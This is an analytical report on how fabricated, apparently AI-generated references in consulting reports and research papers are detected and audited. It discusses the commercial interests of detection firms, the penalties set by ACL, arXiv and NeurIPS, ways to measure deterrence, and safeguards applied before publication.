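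Review sites can earn money by sending customers to the products they recommend. Fritz AI's *GPTZero Review* discloses that it may earn a commission from its links, but also calls itself "independent and unbiased" on the grounds that it doesn't sell a detector. It reports that the University of Chicago ran a benchmark in February 2026 and that GPTZero came first with 99.5% accuracy. Those results come from GPTZero's own rerun of the benchmark, so they don't independently confirm the company's claim. The university's researchers had ranked Pangram first.

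The audited firms also have commercial interests. The Big Four and Accenture sell advice on using AI, and the KPMG report that GPTZero investigated was about the benefits of AI agents. A client might hesitate to buy such advice from a firm that had published a chatbot's output without checking it. These firms therefore have a reason to prefer an explanation like "human error", which Accenture gave for the faults in its agriculture paper, though that explanation may be true.

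Audited firms are also possible customers for the auditor. Shmatko and colleagues write that Deloitte's problem was not its use of AI but its lack of a tool to verify the output, a product GPTZero sells. There is no evidence that GPTZero has treated a firm more leniently for buying its checker. Its impartiality would be easier to trust if it had a rule against auditing its own customers or disclosed which audited firms are customers.

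### What readers can check for themselves

A detection company's finding can be true even if the company profits from it. When GPTZero reports that a citation is false, anyone can check by searching for the cited work, and the company's tables make this easy by listing the citations individually. Outsiders can also use the tables to correct GPTZero's counts, as with Deloitte and KPMG.

Others have confirmed several of GPTZero's findings, as the Financial Times did with those about KPMG's case studies. Kyunghyun Cho, a computer scientist at New York University, checked the citations GPTZero had questioned in one of his NeurIPS papers. He publicly acknowledged the errors and thanked the company.

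Readers can't check a detector score the way they can look up a reference. Submitting the text again only produces another score, from the same company or a competitor. They have to rely on the detector's error rates, which in many cases were measured by the company that sells it. A conflict of interest is therefore a much more serious objection to a detector score than to a finding that a reference is fabricated, when the evidence is attached.

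A detection company's commercial interest still matters when it checks references, because its choice of reports or its definition of "hallucination" can make a table misleading even if every row is correct.

Statements that go against a company's interest deserve more weight. GPTZero's admission that few of the PwC citations were fabricated is more persuasive than its headline. *Frontier models need only one text*, which had a Pangram co-author, found that a general-purpose model could match Pangram's detector, and this finding deserves more weight for the same reason.

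### Safeguards for a commercial auditor

Five safeguards would make a company's findings easier to trust. Some auditors already apply some of them.

| Safeguard | What the auditor would do | Who does it now |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Release the rules, the software version and the evidence for each item | GPTZero publishes its rules and citation tables. Jabarian and Imas put their code online |
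| Release of null results | Name every document examined, including those with no faults | Epoch AI reported results for all its passages. GPTZero has not done this for its 3,000 consulting reports |
| Advance notice | Send the findings to the audited firm and allow time for a reply | Courts, through orders to show cause. Newspapers, when they ask a firm to comment |
| Outside adjudication | Have people with no stake in the result decide each case | Judges. For the Deloitte report, GPTZero used an expert on its own staff |
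| Disclosure of sales interests | State beside the finding what the auditor sells, and to whom | GPTZero and Charlotin advertise openly beside their findings. Fritz AI left out GPTZero's role when it repeated the rerun |

Publishing null results would probably help most, because it would show how common the problem is. GPTZero could post a dated list of reports before scanning them, then publish a result for each one. The headlines would be duller, and firms with clean reports would get free publicity, but the results would also show that the checker can pass careful work.

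A firm given advance notice could quietly replace a faulty report before anyone else saw it. An auditor can prevent this by saving a copy in a public archive before contacting the firm. A week or two of notice would usually be enough for the firm to produce a source that the auditor had missed.

The company could have a university librarian check all its flagged citations, mixed with an equal number that the software had passed. The librarian wouldn't know which citations had been flagged and would receive the same fee whatever the verdicts. This would test for misses as well as false alarms, though only a large sample would contain many misses.

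No general rule requires detection companies to do any of this, and the FTC would not order independent testing even for a company it had accused of deceiving customers. Jabarian and Imas propose regular public audits of detectors, similar to regulators' stress tests of banks, so that users can adjust their cut-offs as the technology changes.

For now, customers are in the best position to insist on independent testing. The client in the rural schools example could refuse to buy a detector unless the company let the client test it on older consulting reports, as the NeurIPS chairs did with older papers, and publish the results.

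## Penalties, corrections and whether exposure deters

Publishers, clients, conferences and courts have mostly chosen among six responses to confirmed fabricated references.

| Response | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| No action | The reference may have had no bearing on the findings | Readers keep looking for the source, and other authors may copy it |
| Correction | Sound work stays available | The author may hunt for real sources that seem to fit the old claims |
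| Withdrawal | Readers learn not to rely on the document | Sound findings disappear along with unsound ones |
| Refund | The client recovers some of its money | Other readers gain nothing |
| Rejection | Authors have a reason to check before they submit | One bad reference can cost as much as 20 |
| Ban | Repeat offenders can't simply submit again | Co-authors may suffer for one person's carelessness |

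A correction is worth little unless the author goes back to the evidence. For the medical paper with 12 non-existent references, the author eventually sent Retraction Watch a third list, in which all 25 sources appeared to be real. The author said that the article's claims "remain unchanged" and that published literature had supported every claim from the start. That may be true, but people can usually find a real paper that sounds relevant to a claim, so a new list needs checking for whether the sources support the claims as well as whether they exist. Tay reports that the publisher retracted the paper.

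In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in his court filing did not exist. He corrected the filing by removing the quotation marks, but left his inaccurate account of the cases in place.

Formal withdrawal reduces the use of a paper. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (Mohasel Arjomandi, 2026) compared 11,788 retracted papers with others from the same journals and years. The retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the comparison papers before retraction and 0.47 times as many two years afterwards, though they still received about two citations each in that second year. Journals publish retraction notices, which databases collect, but a reader who saved a consulting report before the firm took it down usually gets no such warning.

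### ACL: rejection, with a way back

The chairs of ACL 2026 found non-existent references in more than 100 papers they had already accepted. They could use an automated checker at that stage because the papers were about to be published and no longer had to stay anonymous. In ACL's statement, the chairs said the references violated its publication ethics policy "whether human-authored or LLM-generated", so they did not have to prove that AI was involved.

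They rejected all of the papers, though they acknowledged that some authors had already made travel plans. This was at least consistent, since submissions had also been rejected when reviewers noticed false references earlier. Otherwise, authors with inattentive reviewers would have had an advantage.

After a meeting with ACL's executive, the organisers added that the papers "must go through the normal resubmission process". The authors are therefore not banned, but they can't just fix the reference and reclaim their place. Resubmission also burdens new reviewers, who have to assess work that others had already judged good enough. The chairs mention no minimum number of false references, so one bad background citation apparently drew the same penalty as a dozen. They also mention no chance for authors to reply before the decision.

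### arXiv: a ban on the author

arXiv penalises people rather than papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced the terms on X on 14 May 2026. As 404 Media reported, an author who submits unchecked AI output faces a one-year ban, after which a "reputable peer-reviewed venue" must accept each new paper before arXiv will post it.

The peer-review requirement may be less permanent than it sounds. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that suspended authors can request reinstatement and only some will have to submit peer-reviewed work. After three such papers there is typically "no further restraint".

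arXiv finds cases through a detection algorithm and complaints from readers. A moderator must find the evidence and a section chair must confirm it, according to The Next Web. The standard is "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check what a language model produced. A chatbot's leftover offer to make changes meets that standard easily, but a fabricated reference, which arXiv also lists as an example, is weaker proof.

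That makes appeals important. TechSpot reports that authors can appeal, and Dietterich told Nature that moderators will consider the appeals. It would be fairer if each appeal were considered by someone who had not handled the original case.

arXiv typically holds all co-authors responsible, provided they agreed to be listed. For a collaboration of thousands, it would leave the main penalty to the collaboration, though it might suspend the person who posted the paper.

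Critics doubt that arXiv can enforce the rule widely. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Reese Richardson, a research integrity specialist, points out that staff would have to judge thousands of manuscripts a year and answer the appeals. If they pursue only a few cases, authors will have little reason to change. Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, thinks a small number of people produce much of the low-quality AI material, though he told Nature that his evidence is informal. If he is right, the rule would be easier to enforce.

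Natalie Khalil, who founded a company that sells AI-assisted peer review, objected that banned researchers would just publish elsewhere. Dietterich replied that this doesn't oblige arXiv to host their work.

### NeurIPS: a false reference need not invalidate a paper

In January 2026 the NeurIPS board responded much more mildly to GPTZero's list of accepted papers with fabricated references. It told Goldman that even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of language models, their content was "not necessarily invalidated". For example, an author might have asked a chatbot to format a real citation.

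In *Machine learning research is not serious research*, an ironically titled post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Jessica describes a friend who gave a language model a correct list of citations to reformat. The model added a nonexistent paper and listed the friend as one of its authors. Jessica still thinks conferences should treat a fabricated reference like an invented experimental result, whatever the cause, because authors will be tempted to keep taking the risk if fabricated references are tolerated.

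Gelman agreed in the comments. The board's position reminded him of researchers who admit a major error in their data analysis but insist that their conclusions stand, which makes him wonder why they did the analysis. Likewise, he asked, "if the references don't matter, why include them in the first place?" He thinks researchers who say errors don't matter are not serious about their own research, though he does not think machine learning research is unserious.

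The best reply is that authors include many references because reviewers expect them. One commenter pointed to health papers that cite a study of a disease's burden to show that the disease is harmful. Spinellis, in *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, argues that long bibliographies mainly showed that an author had studied the field, and that they no longer do because a chatbot can produce one in seconds. He notes that Einstein's first paper on special relativity had no references. He proposes that conferences require fewer references, each tied to a claim.

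This answers Gelman's question and supports the board on the narrow point of validity. A mathematical proof does not fail because the introduction cites a non-existent survey. But some references support a paper's claims, such as one that supplies a baseline result or shows that an idea is new, and the board did not distinguish these from incidental ones. A sensible rule would be to reject a paper if a claim depends on the false source, and otherwise to require a public correction. A conference could still penalise authors for signing a bibliography they had not checked, without declaring the findings wrong.

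The conference has since become stricter. Its handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) makes authors responsible for every reference and treats hallucinated citations as a violation of its code of conduct. The handbook lists penalties for plagiarism, including rejection of all the author's papers under consideration, but the passage on citations names no penalty. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports that both NeurIPS and ICLR consider fabricated citations grounds for rejection or retraction, which the board's earlier statement gave authors no reason to expect.

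Gelman also criticised penalties that depend on a paper's standing. A commenter had quoted an email from AISTATS, a smaller conference, whose chairs demoted papers by one level if an author had broken the rules by using a language model to write reviews. Fifteen papers that would have been posters were rejected, but a paper chosen for a spotlight would still be presented as a poster.

### Whether one false reference predicts other faults

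Dietterich defends arXiv's ban partly by asking of careless authors, "what else are they not checking for?" It is reasonable to suspect that they leave other things unchecked too, but there is little direct evidence of this.

Faults in references cluster. Eleven of İlter's 13 fabricated references were in two of the 50 papers. One of those papers also had six of the 41 metadata errors, the most of any paper, and the other had the most partial matches. An auditor who finds one fabricated reference should therefore check the rest of the list, but can't infer from it that the experiments are wrong too.

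False references also seem to accompany heavy use of AI. Edward Tian of GPTZero told Goldman that around half of the affected NeurIPS papers were probably AI-generated or involved heavy AI use. He gave no comparable figure for the other papers at the conference. AI-written prose is also not itself a flaw in the research.

The closest large study concerns a different warning sign, citations of already retracted papers. Mohasel Arjomandi recorded which of 10.5 million biomedical papers cited work retracted by January 2024, then counted retractions over the next 33 months. This order matters because a screening tool also has to make its prediction before anyone knows the outcome.

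Papers that cited retracted work had about three times the odds of later retraction as other papers in the same journal and year. But journals later retracted only 683 of the 218,561 papers that cited retracted work, or 0.3%, and 84% of all the papers they retracted had not cited any.

Fabricated references could be a stronger sign, since an author can cite a retracted paper after reading it carefully but can't have read one that doesn't exist. But the connection may be weaker than the study suggests. Guillaume Cabanac, whose software finds papers that cite retracted work, has posted comments on more than 1,700 such papers to prompt readers to reassess them, and some of those comments may have led to retractions.

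ACL's rejected papers would allow a direct test. Researchers could match 100 of them with 100 accepted papers on similar topics and draw 20 genuine references at random from each. Readers who did not know which group a paper came from would check whether the sources supported the claims. If 17% of citations in ordinary papers are wrong, as in medicine, a difference of about five percentage points between the groups would probably be detectable. Rerunning the papers' code would also test the experiments.

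### Whether exposure has changed conduct

After Deloitte's refund, GPTZero exposed reports by EY, KPMG, PwC and Accenture, and the number of court decisions about false citations kept rising. Wider use of AI and closer checking also raise the count, so these later cases don't show that exposure fails to deter.

Many of the documents are also too old to test whether exposure deters. Some of PwC's reports date from 2024. KPMG published its report in October 2025, the month in which Deloitte agreed to the refund, so KPMG could hardly have learned from that case. Court cases have a similar delay. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes $3,000 sanctions that a Delaware judge imposed in November 2026 over a brief from the previous year.

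The same applies to research papers. Tay quotes figures from Topaz and colleagues showing that biomedical papers contained 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. *Testing Our Foundations* reports that 2.3% of papers at a 2026 computing education conference had at least one fabricated reference. It was written before arXiv announced its ban, so the figures are useful only as a baseline.

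A fall in false references could also be misleading. If Sakai and colleagues repeated their count of published papers for ACL 2026, they should find fewer false references, because the chairs removed more than 100 affected papers before publication. To see whether authors had become more careful, the researchers would need to examine the papers as submitted.

For consulting firms, the right comparison would use publication dates, not the dates of exposure. A researcher would draw random reports from before and after October 2025, from firms that journalists had exposed and from similar firms that they had not, and check them all in the same way. Suppose the share of reports with a fabricated reference fell from 4% to 3% at the exposed firms but rose from 4% to 6% at the others. The estimated effect of exposure would be:

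(3 − 4) − (6 − 4) = −3 percentage points

This would probably be an underestimate, since the other firms had read about Deloitte too.

A conference could get a clearer answer from an experiment. It would apply the same rule to all authors but remind a random half of them, before the deadline, that it will check every reference. If 2% of papers without the reminder contained a fabricated reference and the reminder cut this to 1%, about 2,300 papers in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. NeurIPS already runs randomised experiments on its review process and received 21,575 valid submissions to its main track in 2025.

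### How authors may adapt

Richardson's worry about selective enforcement can be put in numbers. Suppose an author would need two hours to check a bibliography by hand, that an unchecked bibliography has a 5% chance of containing a fabricated reference, and that the author would give up 500 hours of work to avoid a ban. If arXiv catches and punishes 2% of offenders, the expected cost of not checking is:

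0.05 × 0.02 × 500 = 0.5 hours

A selfish author would take the risk. If arXiv caught 20%, the expected cost would be five hours and checking would pay.

But an author who can run reference-checking software in five minutes has reason to do so even at the lower detection rate. The ban could then remove many fabricated references without making anyone read more carefully. Reading 40 sources closely enough to check every claim might take ten hours, and an auditor who tests only whether sources exist will never penalise an author for skipping this.

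Suppose the consulting firm runs a checker on its rural schools report before publication. The checker flags the Harrow and Osei citation, and a junior analyst asks a chatbot for a real article on the same subject to replace it. The report now passes an existence check, but the 12 percent claim is no better supported. The firm has also removed the clue that would have made a suspicious reader examine the claim.

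Search tools that retrieve real papers have a similar effect. Authors who use no checker leave more errors for auditors to find. Tay cites a survey of 97 researchers for *GhostCite* in which 41.5% said they copied formatted references without checking them.

Detection software may also have to change often. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that arXiv's main difficulty is testing and deploying new tools, which have a "short useful lifetime" as AI improves and users react. A conference that wants to know whether its penalties work should therefore do support checks on a random sample of papers each year. If fabricated references fall while unsupported claims stay level, authors have probably just started using reference-checking software.

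### What institutions can do before publication

An outside audit usually comes after readers have had a chance to rely on a document. Institutions can act earlier and ask for material that outsiders never see.

#### Checks at submission

A check at submission lets an author fix or explain a reference before it does harm. According to Goldman, ICLR has hired GPTZero to check submissions during peer review. Springer Nature has an in-house tool that looks for irrelevant references. However, its research integrity director warned Retraction Watch that simple tools for spotting fabricated references can produce false positives.

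Asking reviewers to watch for false references is not enough. NeurIPS gave its reviewers that instruction in 2025, but GPTZero still found fabricated references in more than 50 accepted papers. The instruction may have helped somewhat, but nobody has published how many false references the reviewers caught.

Spinellis suggests making the check easier by embedding each reference's registered DOI data in the paper, so that software could compare it with the official record. A person would then need to examine only the references without DOIs. Spinellis acknowledges that this comparison would not show whether a source supports the claim it is cited for.

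#### Contract terms

Clients seldom publish the AI terms in their consulting contracts, so outsiders can't tell whether those terms work. The closest equivalent with measured results is ICML's rules for peer reviewers. The organisers caught violations in about 1% of all reviews, even though the reviewers responsible had agreed to the AI ban in advance.

A client can improve on this by checking before it pays. If five of a report's 100 citations are bad and the client examines 20 at random, it has a 68% chance of finding at least one. The contract could require the firm to recheck the whole report at its own expense if the client finds a bad citation.

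A firm's own policy offers less protection. The firm in Brinsa's account had an AI policy and had trained over 200 people, and the lawyer who filed the false quotations chaired its AI subcommittee. He had to pay $2,500, but the firm was not penalized. This one failure doesn't show that training is useless, because errors that training prevents never reach a court.

#### Disclosure rules

Disclosure can tell an auditor where to look, but it depends on authors being honest and knowing what to report. The chairs of the NeurIPS position-paper track found authors' declarations too unreliable to be the only basis for deciding cases. The main track asks authors to describe language models that are an important or unusual part of their method, but not those they used for editing. Under that rule, an author who had a chatbot reformat the bibliography may have nothing to declare, although this is one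 way false references get in.

#### Provenance records

Provenance records can contain evidence that the finished text lacks. For instance, they could show whether a person actually made Accenture's "human error". Spinellis proposes that authors archive their literature searches, including the queries and the papers retrieved, so that readers can check whether anyone found a source before citing it.

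Some researchers already keep such records for their analysis. Mohasel Arjomandi used Claude Opus 5.5 to write code and draft text, disclosed this, and saved the settings and results of every run. He also wrote down the study's design before seeing any outcomes and recorded a digital fingerprint of the file, which would reveal any later change. But he kept the fingerprint in his own notebook rather than an outside registry, so readers have to trust him about the date. A client could avoid this problem by having the firm write in a shared workspace that the client controls.
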